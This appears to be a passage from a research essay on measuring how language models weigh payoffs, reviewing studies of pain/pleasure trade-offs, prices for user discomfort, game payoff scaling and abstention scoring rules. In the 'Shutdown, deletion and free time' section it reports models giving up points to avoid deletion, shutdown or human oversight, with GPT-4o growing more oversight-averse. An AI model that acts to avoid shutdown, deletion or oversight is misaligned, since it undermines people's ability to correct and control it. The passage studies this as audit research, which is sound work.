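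They then tested whether this information affects the choice. They added the direction from the average activation for pain to the average activation for pleasure to the model's activations in varying amounts. The effect was strongest, among the places they tested, at the output of the attention mechanism in the fifteenth layer. Before the intervention, the model had a 78% chance of picking 2 over 3 (log-odds of 1.25). A large shift towards pleasure raised this to about 96%, and a large shift towards pain lowered it to about 28%.

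Small pushes had almost no effect in the layers where Bianco and Shiller measured them, and a large push in the fourteenth layer had the opposite effect. Replacing the whole activation at one point in the sixteenth layer with the average for pain or pleasure changed nothing. Bianco and Shiller conclude that many parts of the model probably contribute to the choice.

These results show where an intervention can change the answer, which is evidence about the decision but much weaker evidence about how the model values pain. The intervention could make pain seem worse or just make the digit 2 more likely, and both would change the log-odds. The direction of the effect is also puzzling. In the pain prompts, 3 is the painful option, so an intervention towards pain should make 2 more attractive, but on average it made 3 more likely. The average may include pleasure prompts, in which weaker pleasure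 is a reason to pick 3, so the intervention may still have changed how the model values the options.

Gemma was also a poor subject for studying trade-offs. It never picked 3 in 498 valid responses on the numerical pain scale, so its activations distinguished levels of pain that made no difference to its choices. A model that switches its choice at some level of pain on the scale would provide stronger evidence of valuation. A push that makes pain seem worse should make the model switch at a lower level, even when the experimenter moves the pain to a different digit.

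### Euros for a user's discomfort

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) measured prices without telling the models to maximise anything. The model acts as an assistant that decides whether to accept offers for a user, who would receive a sum of money for waiting longer, walking further, going hungry or taking an electric shock. The sums ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, and each model answered each offer five times. The table gives the sum at which each model would accept half the time.

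| | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | Under €0.10 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

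The price of an hour's wait differs by a factor of about 55 between Gemini and Claude. Claude might put more weight on the user's time, or less on the user's money. If a euro has constant value for a given model, that value cancels out of the ratios between the model's prices. GPT-4o prices the shock at 28 times the hour's wait, while Claude prices it at less than half the price of the wait. With constant values, a difference in how the two models value a euro can't explain this, so they must rank the discomforts differently.

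Most of the models switched abruptly from refusing to accepting, so the design gives a fairly precise estimate of the payoff at which a model starts accepting under a particular prompt, but little information about temperature.

The responses also show human associations with money interfering with the models' choices. Every model had at least one scenario in which it tended to turn down money that came with no inconvenience. When Cedro and colleagues asked for an explanation, the responses often described such offers as suspicious. DeepSeek and Llama sometimes refused €10, €100 or €1,000 although they accepted slightly smaller sums. Asking the models to reason first reduced both effects but also changed the prices, with Mixtral's price for an hour's wait falling from €7.95 to €0.55.

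Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. When the user asked for advice in the first person, Gemini's price for an hour rose from €0.20 to €1.19, while GPT-4o's fell from €5.32 to €2.49. Llama's price was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese it refused every sum up to €1,000. Cedro and colleagues found by accident that changing a single space could turn Gemini's acceptance into a refusal, at a sampling temperature of 0. An auditor who compares two versions of a model in euros therefore needs to use the same prompt for both, and should repeat the comparison with several wordings.

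These prices also describe how a model balances a user's money against that user's comfort. They don't show what the model would give up for money of its own. In an audit of honest reporting, a payment to the user might look like compensation for the mistake, while a payment to the model would look more like a bribe.

### Shutdown, deletion and free time

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that might matter to an AI. In five versions of the prompt, picking 3 led to shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, less computing power, restricted capabilities or human oversight. In a sixth, picking 2 led to free time. The prompts again told the model to maximise points. The study tested eight models on all six outcomes, giving 48 combinations, at levels from 0 to 10 with 50 runs per level.

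In 26 combinations (54.2%), the analysis found no trade-off. It classed another 17 as weak trade-offs, 4 as sharp thresholds and 1 as a smooth trade-off. The paper treats the lack of trade-offs as evidence that current models lack unified preferences. But a model that consistently follows the instruction to maximise points would also show no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 did not respond to free time or a shutdown, and the paper remarks that the Claude models were very reluctant to abandon the stated goal. The experiment can't show what a model would do without the instruction.

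Deletion produced the clearest switches. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point as soon as there was any chance of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk up to 40% and refused it from 50%. Neither model showed any randomness around its switch, so these results give a switch point for each model but no estimate of the slope of its choice curve.

The only smooth curve came from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the restricted-capabilities prompt, with a slope of −0.72 per level and a switching point of 5.15. But that prompt described its scale as running from "no shutdown time" to the "longest shutdown imaginable", which is wording from the shutdown version, so it is unclear whether the model was responding to lost capabilities, a shutdown or just the number. In the shutdown prompt itself, the model's switching point was 0.49.

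Described outcomes have another problem, which appears at level 0. Nothing happens at that level, so a model told to maximise points should always pick 3. GPT-4o's fitted curves for shutdown and free time cross 50% well below zero, at −5.56 and −3.46, so it usually gave up the extra point to avoid a shutdown of no length or to gain free time of no length. Merely mentioning the outcome seems to have affected its choice. If that effect is the same at every level, it acts like a constant lean towards one position and shifts only the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

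Outcomes such as a shutdown might also matter because they would stop the model from earning more points. The value of the outcome would then depend on the value of points, and the two would not simply add up. To test this, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck told the models that they were playing the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which suggests that it was not choosing to protect future points. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, and its switching point fell from 7.34 to 3.82, although oversight does not threaten future points.

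In the final-round test, GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant. *Beyond Mimicry* counts this as partial support for the idea that the model was protecting its future score. The evidence is weak because the slope only went from −0.20 to −0.16, and the test used 10 runs per level instead of 50. With so few runs, even the original slope would have been borderline significant.

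### Coins for entering a room

The experiments above repeat the same kind of question in separate conversations. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, instead let three Claude models explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room held messages on topics that the model had said it liked, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The model could explore freely in one condition, and the other two conditions added coins after it had read four messages.

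| | Favourite topics | Coding problems | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 20 coins | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Reward for entering | 2 coins | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The model started with 200 coins when rooms charged for entry and with none when rooms paid it to enter. Both schemes favour choices the model presumably wouldn't make without the coins, so a shift away from its favourite topics would show that the coins had some influence.

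If a model starts visiting the criticism room when entry earns 20 coins, that would not show that it was trading coins against its preferences. It may be accepting unpleasant messages for a large enough reward, or it may be picking the action with the highest number. Each room had only one payoff in each condition, so the design gives no curve, slope or indifference point. One remedy would be to keep the criticism room's payoff the highest but vary its lead over the others. A model that picks the highest number would go there even for a lead of one coin, while a model that dislikes criticism would go only when the lead was large enough.

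The moves within a long session are also not independent. The prompt shows the model its earlier actions, so one early decision can influence dozens of later ones. An analyst should therefore count each session as one observation, which gives ten per model in each condition.

### Wording an offer without a goal

A prompt doesn't have to state a goal. *Cash or Comfort* describes an offer and asks whether the model accepts. For the agent that has made a mistake, a similar prompt might read: "You can report the mistake or leave it unreported. If you leave it unreported, you receive 5 points. Which do you choose?" The prompt should avoid words such as "game", "win" and "score" because they hint at a goal.

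Without the instruction, the agent may ignore the points, which would mean that any earlier sensitivity to them came from following the instruction. The auditor could then add a milder sentence, such as "Points are worth having, but other things matter too", which gives points some weight without making the highest total the correct answer. The points-only choices that measure the slope must include the same sentence, so that a point is worth the same in both sets of choices.

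Points are usually the best first choice, because the auditor can vary them finely and they carry the fewest associations. Money suits tasks that already involve somebody's money, such as booking travel for a user, because the prompt can naturally say whose money it is. An auditor who needs a described outcome can vary it by a measurable quantity, such as minutes of waiting or the outcome's probability. If the agent maximises expected reward and believes the stated odds, a 20% chance of deletion is twice as bad as a 10% chance. But Claude Opus 4.1 refused even the smallest chance offered, which suggests that an agent may treat some risks as forbidden instead of weighing them.

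## Whether choices change as they should when payoffs are multiplied

An agent that values every point equally should find 120 points against 70 a much easier choice than 12 against 7. If the mapping is a straight line and the temperature stays fixed, multiplying every payoff by k gives

log(P(X)/P(Y)) = κ · (k·m(X) − k·m(Y)) / τ = k · κ · (m(X) − m(Y)) / τ

The log-odds grow by the same factor as the payoffs, so the agent's choices become less random. An experimenter can check this without knowing κ or τ. The table shows how often several invented agents would take the larger of two payoffs before and after both are multiplied by ten.

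| Agent | Original payoffs | Payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Values points on a straight line | 62% | 99% |
| Has a square-root mapping | 62% | 83% |
| Has a logarithmic mapping | 62% | 62% |
| Judges payoffs against the range on offer | 62% | 62% |
| Ignores the points | 50% | 50% |
| Always takes the larger payoff | 100% | 100% |

Partial sharpening shows how curved the mapping is. The square-root agent's log-odds rise from 0.5 to 1.58, a factor of 3.16. This factor is 10 to the power 0.5, and 0.5 is the exponent of the agent's mapping. The experimenter has to average out any position bias first, because it doesn't grow with the payoffs.

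Unchanged choices are harder to interpret, because four very different agents in the table produce them. The hardest case is the agent that always takes the larger payoff, since it may be following the straight-line rule perfectly. Suppose its log-odds are 5 at the original payoffs and 50 after the increase. At the original payoffs, it takes the larger one 99.3% of the time and would make no mistakes in about half of all runs of 100 trials. Two perfect records therefore can't be used to identify the mapping.

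If an agent errs too rarely to measure, the experimenter can make the payoffs smaller. Dividing them by ten should lower log-odds of 5 to 0.5, where errors are common enough. Doubling the payoffs is a better step than multiplying them by ten, because an agent that starts by choosing the larger payoff 62% of the time should then choose it 73%, 88% and 98% of the time, which lets the experimenter see the whole curve. An agent that never errs even when choosing between 0.0012 and 0.0007 points is probably just comparing the numbers.

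### Prisoner's dilemmas on ten scales

Much of the evidence from language models comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10. As the payoffs shrank, GPT-4o defected more and Mistral Large defected less, while Claude 3.5 Haiku showed only a weak and inconsistent response. (The paper also states that the lowest stakes brought the highest penalties in every model, which fits badly with Mistral's curve.)

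Many of the same researchers then ran a much larger experiment. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play against copies of themselves at ten payoff scales between 0.01 and 1,000. In the prompt, they described a criminal interrogation, asked each player to minimise its penalties, and told it that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the original scale, each player's penalty was 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, its penalty was 0 and the other's was 10. The models played 10,000 games of ten rounds, each in one of five languages, and made 200,000 decisions in total.

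Han and colleagues test the models against a benchmark of no change at all, because multiplying every payoff leaves the best strategy as it was. This is the right benchmark for a player that never errs, but a partly random one should behave differently. If the player thinks its partner will cooperate with probability q, defecting in a single round saves it 4 − 2q penalty points on average, and its log-odds of defecting are

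k · κ · (4 − 2q) / τ

With q at one half and a slope κ/τ of 0.4 per point, the player defects 50% of the time at a scale of 0.01, 77% at the original scale, and almost always at a scale of 10. The prospect of cooperation in later rounds can make cooperating the better choice. In either case, the player should choose the better option more often as the scale increases.

The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. It also gives the average number of rounds, out of ten, in which a player's move differed from the closest-matching of four textbook strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, copying the partner's last move, and changing its own move only after a bad result.

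| | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Departures at scale 0.01 | Departures at scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 1.70 | 2.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed by more than chance would explain, but few of the changes look like choices becoming more certain. The largest changes came at the low end of the payoff scale, and there was no consistent pattern between the original payoffs and payoffs a thousand times larger. If reward rose in proportion to the stated payoffs, choices would become nearly certain long before that point. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely settled into a fixed pattern of play, and Gemini, Qwen and Claude followed the four textbook strategies less closely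 as the stakes rose. Only Grok's play became clearly more regular. Departures from the textbook strategies are an imperfect measure of randomness, because a player can consistently follow a different strategy.

Cooperation rates are also a poor measure of how a model values points, because they depend on what the model expects of its partner. Expecting retaliation gives a player a reason to cooperate that it wouldn't have if it expected only one round. Since the partner was a copy of the same model, a small change in the opening moves could alter the rest of the game. The five models also tended to repeat their own last move, and this tendency was stronger than their response to their partner's last move, so the ten rounds of a game are not independent evidence.

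### Payoffs below one

At the two lowest scales, where no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when described as cooperative, GPT-5.4 Nano showed no difference, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when described as selfish. For Gemini, describing the player as cooperative lowered cooperation by 46 percentage points at the two lowest scales and raised it by 22 at the larger ones.

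Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they suggest that fractions are rare in such prompts and split into tokens differently, that the story and the persona don't shrink with the payoffs, and that training differs between companies. Another possibility is that the models sometimes treat the penalties as rewards. In that case, the move that counts as cooperation earns the larger number whatever the partner does, so a selfish player should choose it, while two cooperative players would earn the most together by both making the other move. This would produce the reversal that the experiment found. Huynh and colleagues had suspected the same mistake in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to maximise its penalties when it played in Vietnamese at a scale of 0.1.

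If this explanation is right, κ was negative in those conditions, and any temperature calculated from the choices would be meaningless. The explanation also complicates the advice to shrink payoffs when a model never errs. An experimenter can avoid fractions by stating payoffs as whole-number gains, but should first check that the model prefers the larger gain at every scale.

The wording of the prompts explains some, but not all, of the differences between languages. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties while telling the player to maximise its reward. Yet four of the five models responded most to the scale of the payoffs in English, where the wording was consistent.

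### Fifty cents, fifty dollars or five thousand per point

Another way to multiply payoffs is to keep the number of points the same and change what each point is worth. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o play three games for points worth a hypothetical $0.50 each. Raising the value of a point to $50 or $5,000 did not affect the results.

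Most of the choices left little room for an effect. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time on average. The one set of payoffs that divided its choices about evenly would make a better test. It comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. GPT-4o accepted the least generous division 54% of the time, although rejecting it meant getting 10 points instead of 15. Those five points are worth $2.50 at the lowest rate and $25,000 at the highest. If operative reward were proportional to money, this 10,000-fold increase would turn log-odds of 0.16 into 1,600, and the model would always make the same choice. Even an agent that dislikes unfair divisions should become this consistent if its dislike also grows in proportion to the money.

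Changing the points themselves also had little effect on GPT-4o's behaviour. Its cooperation rate as first mover stayed between 94% and 100% across six sets of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Among 112 people in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, the rate ranged from 18% to 43% and tended to rise when cooperation was more rewarding.

A fitted temperature can hide this insensitivity. Lu and colleagues fitted a softmax model with terms for envy, guilt and moral concern, and estimated a noise parameter of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 7.19 for the human subjects. An agent that cooperates almost regardless of the payoffs also gets a low noise parameter, because a large guilt parameter accounts for its cooperation. The estimates alone therefore don't show that GPT-4o pursues its payoffs about four times as reliably as a person. Lu and colleagues treat the parameters as a summary of behaviour,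 not as the language model's real preferences.

Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, did the opposite in the same games and almost never cooperated, except to accept offers in the ultimatum game. An agent that maximises its own points would do the same, and their choices leave just as little variation for a test of scale.

### Gambles from $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the stakes much further, using gambles that don't depend on a partner's behaviour. Each gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average value, so a gamble worth $10 on average paid $5 or $15. The average rose in steps from $10 to $10 million. At each step, the models chose between the gamble and a sure sum, with 41 different sums offered 50 times each.

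The result is the discount a model accepts for certainty. A model with a 5% discount is indifferent between a gamble worth $10 on average and a sure $9.50.

| | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |
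| Qwen3-8B | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up a gamble worth $10 million on average for a sure $7.6 million, a discount of 24%. The discounts of the two smaller open-weight models showed no trend as the stakes rose.

These figures rule out square-root and logarithmic mappings for the four frontier models. Under either mapping, multiplying every payoff by the same factor leaves the discount unchanged, so it would stay at 7% with a square root and 13% with a logarithm. The models' discount grows from 5% to 15%, which requires either a mapping that curves more sharply at large sums or a model that chooses more cautiously when the stakes sound high.

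People also become more cautious as stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues cite Holt and Laury's 2002 finding that people's relative risk aversion increased with the size of real payoffs, and note that people generally take fewer risks with real money than with hypothetical money. The frontier models faced only hypothetical sums, so their caution resembles the human response to real money. The models may have learned this caution from human writing, or safety training may have taught them to be careful when a lot is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues consider both explanations and favour neither.

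The prisoner's dilemma results fit the human pattern less well. According to Han and colleagues, changing the stakes usually has a modest effect on people's choices, shifts them in the same direction within a given game, and matters most when the stakes are large relative to income. Multiplying the payoffs shifted the language models' choices in different directions, and some models' choices changed a lot.

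The discounts don't show whether choices sharpened as payoffs grew. A model with a straight-line mapping and a temperature of $1 would choose inconsistently when the sure sum was within about $3 of its indifference point, whatever the size of the gamble. That band is wide when the gamble averages $10, but undetectable at $10 million, where neighbouring sure sums were $250,000 apart. If a model instead judged payoffs against their range, the band would be the same percentage of the gamble at every level. An experiment can distinguish these two cases only if the model tested sometimes chooses inconsistently.

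### Changing the currency

Multiplying dollar amounts changes both the numbers in the prompt and the money at stake. Converting the prices to another currency changes only the numbers. One US dollar buys about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars, so a room at HK$2,400 costs about US$308. A model that accounts for the exchange rate should choose the same room in either currency. If it responds only to the numbers, switching the prices to US dollars should affect its choice as if the room had become 87% cheaper.

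If an agent values money linearly, multiplying every sum by ten should make it choose its preferred sum more consistently, while converting the sums to another currency should not change its choices. An agent that judges payoffs relative to their range also passes the currency test, but its choices don't become more consistent when the sums increase.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, three models chose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs, with prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Their choices implied prices for extras such as access to the hotel's club, and the fitted price coefficients also give each model's temperature in Hong Kong dollars.

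| | Price of club access | Price in US$, if the model converts | Temperature | Temperature in US$, if the model converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$849 | 109 | HK$43 | 5.50 |
| GPT-4o | HK$1,349 | 173 | HK$181 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$1,874 | 240 | HK$484 | 62 |

If a model responded only to the numbers, its figures would stay the same, so Gemini would still pay 849 US dollars for the club. Because the sampling temperature was 0, these temperatures reflect whatever the listed features of the rooms did not explain.

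A sentence about who pays can change the value a model places on money far more than a change of currency should. When the prompt said that the user's company was covering everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable, Gemini's price for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the cost of the most expensive room. Its prices for all six extras rose by factors of 26 to 131. The simplest explanation is that the model put much less weight on money, since a fall in κ raises every price at once. The uneven factors suggest that it also put more weight on some comforts than before. An auditor who multiplies payoffs should therefore leave every sentence about who pays and who benefits unchanged.

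### Newer models and abrupt switching

When people choose between a gamble and a sure payment, the share choosing the sure payment usually increases gradually as the payment rises. Mikaelson and colleagues rarely saw this in language models. Of the models in their main comparison, only Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several of the 21 situations tested. Most of the others went from always gambling to always taking the sure payment in a single step.

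This happened at a sampling temperature of 1, so the sampling settings did not force the models to be consistent. In the game played for tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of only 0.03 tokens across runs. If a model picks the gamble in all 50 trials against a sure 9 tokens, and the sure payment in all 50 trials when it is 10 tokens, its choice temperature (the noise in its choices, measured in tokens) is very probably below about 0.2 tokens.

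Even that upper limit assumes that the softmax rule applies. The gamble was worth exactly 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral softmax agent would choose it over a sure 10 tokens half the time, however low its temperature. A certainty equivalent of 9.5 means that the model chose the sure payment instead. It may prefer certainty very slightly, or it may be following a rule such as "take the sure payment unless the gamble is worth more".

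The models' written reasoning suggests such a rule. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. They had two other language models classify 13,538 responses in which a model chose the option with the lower average payoff, along with a sample of responses in which it chose the higher. In six of the seven families, the newer model chose the higher average more often. When the older models chose the lower average, they gave the details of the story more weight than the averages they had calculated. Most of the older models stated an average in at least 93% of these responses, and they rarely miscalculated it.

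Newer models more often ignore the scenario. Among responses that chose the higher average, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Details had shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of the scenarios tested and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but they shifted the successors' choices in only one, a decision about a pension fund's investments. The choices therefore changed in the same way as the written explanations, which on their own may not reflect what drives a choice.

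Consistency doesn't by itself show that a model is calculating averages. In scenarios where a bad result would trigger a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing, models avoided the risk however the researchers reworded the prompt. Rewording changed their choices much more when the bad result was a lower quantity with no stated consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model chooses consistently whenever the prompt leaves it with one obvious rule, whether that rule is to maximise the average or never to risk the disaster.

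A model that calculates averages in one game also doesn't necessarily do so in others. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly risk-neutral when it played for tokens but accepted a discount of about 8% at $10 million. Llama 4 Maverick showed no trend across the dollar gambles but became more cautious in another set of bare numerical gambles as the stakes and the spread of outcomes increased. An auditor therefore can't assume that a mapping measured at one scale or in one format holds in others.

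A model that chooses by calculation makes the same choice when the payoffs are multiplied by ten, because 120 exceeds 70 just as 12 exceeds 7. We can't tell from its perfect record with numbers how erratic it is when arithmetic doesn't give the answer, such as when it decides whether to report a mistake.

Refusals can also prevent the measurement. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every prompt in which it had to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens could not be exchanged for anything, while Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 prompts. In a scenario about its own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. If an analyst discards the refusals, nearly all the remaining answers come from prompts with the sure option first, and averaging over both orders no longer removes position bias.

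## Whether models follow a stated scoring rule when deciding to answer

A language model can choose 120 points over 70 just by comparing two numbers. A quiz that penalises mistakes is a harder test of whether points influence its decisions. Suppose the prompt says that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model can't simply choose the highest payoff, because that requires a correct answer. It has to decide whether to answer, and the better choice depends on both the payoffs and its chance of being right.

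### The answering threshold

If the model's chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · L

points. Silence earns 0, so a model that wants as many points as possible should answer only when this average is positive, which means when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3 points, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 90% for 9 points, and 99% for 100 points.

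The threshold doesn't depend on what a point is worth to the model or on how random its choices are. If the mapping is a straight line, the log-odds of answering are

κ · (p − (1 − p) · L) / τ

which cross zero at the same p for every positive κ and τ. With L = 3 and p = 0.8, a model with a slope κ/τ of 10 per point answers 88% of the time and one with a slope of 1 answers 55% of the time, but both answer half the time when p is 0.75. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't move the threshold either, because the penalty is still three times the prize. The test can therefore show whether payoffs enter the model's decision, but not what a point is worth.

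A model may also have a reason to answer that is unrelated to points, such as training that rewarded helpfulness. If this reason is worth h points to the model, the threshold becomes (L − h)/(1 + L). κ matters here, as it does for any value measured in points. With h = 1, a penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 50% instead of 75%, and a penalty of 9 points gives 80% instead of 90%. A threshold in the wrong place therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the points, but a threshold that doesn't change as the penalty grows is much stronger evidence that it does.

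### Putting the rule in the prompt

Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks and argue that it encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. They propose adding a scoring rule to every question, with a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. (The paper prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have similarly penalised wrong answers.

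The proposed wording also includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A model could comply by following that instruction, without working anything out from the points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They describe the aim as testing whether a model changes how often it abstains when the stated stakes change. In the newer version of the rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. If the model's chance of being correct is p, answering earns p on average, so the threshold for answering is still t.

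The two versions can still produce different behaviour in an agent that chooses partly at random. At a 90% threshold, a model that is 95% sure gains 0.5 points on average by answering under the penalty version, but only 0.05 under the newer one. With a logistic slope of 4 per point, it answers 88% of the time under the penalty version and 55% under the newer one.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports Kalai and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to match the score of 0 that always abstaining would have earned on the penalty scale. They averaged between −0.05 and −0.31 points per question at the 75% threshold and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 90%. These scores can't show whether the models gave the penalty too little weight or overestimated their own knowledge.

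### Naming the reply and raising the threshold

Moon designed experiments to separate such explanations. They use 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of training in each of four open model families. The checkpoints answered short factual questions under the newer rule. In half the conditions, Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained, and includes three larger models that Moon tested separately.

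| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B, without the line | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 |

At the 75% threshold, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when a higher threshold should raise it.

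An abstention rate of 93% can rise by at most 7 points. The rate without the line could have risen much more, but it fell. Moon also found four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

A flat rate would be consistent with the rule if the models believed that almost none of their answers had even a 50% chance of being right. Such beliefs would be far too pessimistic. Moon asked the models to judge their own answers and used the known results to correct those judgments. Based on the corrected estimates, 46% of the answers met a 50% threshold, and 71% of those were right.

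Decisions on individual questions also conflict with the rule. A model that follows the rule with fixed beliefs may answer at a low threshold and abstain at a higher one, but never the reverse. Without the line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. Random sampling can't explain these reversals, because the models always output the most probable token. The models might be sensitive to small changes in the prompt, or the stated threshold might change their confidence.

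Rewording the same 75% threshold affected how often the checkpoints abstained much more than changing the number did. The checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt stated a 3-point penalty, on 35% under one paraphrase of the rule and on 10% under another. They abstained on 55% when given a line that invited them to say "I don't know" but didn't mention points or a threshold.

### Supplying the probability

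A model that misjudges its own knowledge could apply the rule perfectly and still abstain on the wrong questions. To remove this source of error, Moon showed each model its earlier answers to 50 questions, each with a stated probability between 20% and 95% that the answer was correct. The prompt then gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare the stated probability with the rule's threshold for answering.

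Moon measures how much the threshold changes these decisions. When the supplied probability is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, a model that follows the rule always answers at a 50% threshold and never answers at 90%, so its probability of answering falls from 1 to 0. When the supplied probability is 20%, 40% or 95%, the model should act the same way at both thresholds, so its probability of answering shouldn't fall. Moon's score is the average fall in the first group minus the average fall in the second. The subtraction prevents a model from scoring well just by abstaining more whenever the prompt mentions a higher threshold. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0.

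The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.039.

Noise also lowers this score. A softmax agent with a slope of 4 per point scores only about 0.11, even though its thresholds are exactly right. The supplied probability at which a model answers half the time is more informative, because noise alone doesn't change it. For the final version of OLMo 3 7B, this switching point was 55%, 64% and 68% at stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. It moved only about a third as far as the rule requires. For the final version of Tulu 3, the estimated switching point fell from 11% to 5%, although both estimates are below the lowest probability Moon supplied.

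Poor self-knowledge probably doesn't explain OLMo 3's results, because its decisions depended far more on the supplied probability than on its own judgment of the answer. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's decisions depended about equally on both, so the probe didn't fully remove self-assessment from them.

When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the percentages, the models' average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. An auditor who measures the effect of points in a purely numerical game may therefore overestimate their effect on decisions about real content.

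Some larger models also did better when the probability was supplied. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, although Moon tested each on only 20 questions. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. OLMo 2 32B's abstention rate also barely responded to the threshold, yet at the 75% threshold it averaged 0.33 points per question on the penalty scale, comfortably better than always abstaining. A model can score well at one threshold because its level of caution happens to suit that threshold.

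### Penalties of up to 100 points

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Under the scoring rule in each prompt, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The researchers told the models to maximise expected reward but gave no threshold for answering, so the models had to work it out from the payoffs.

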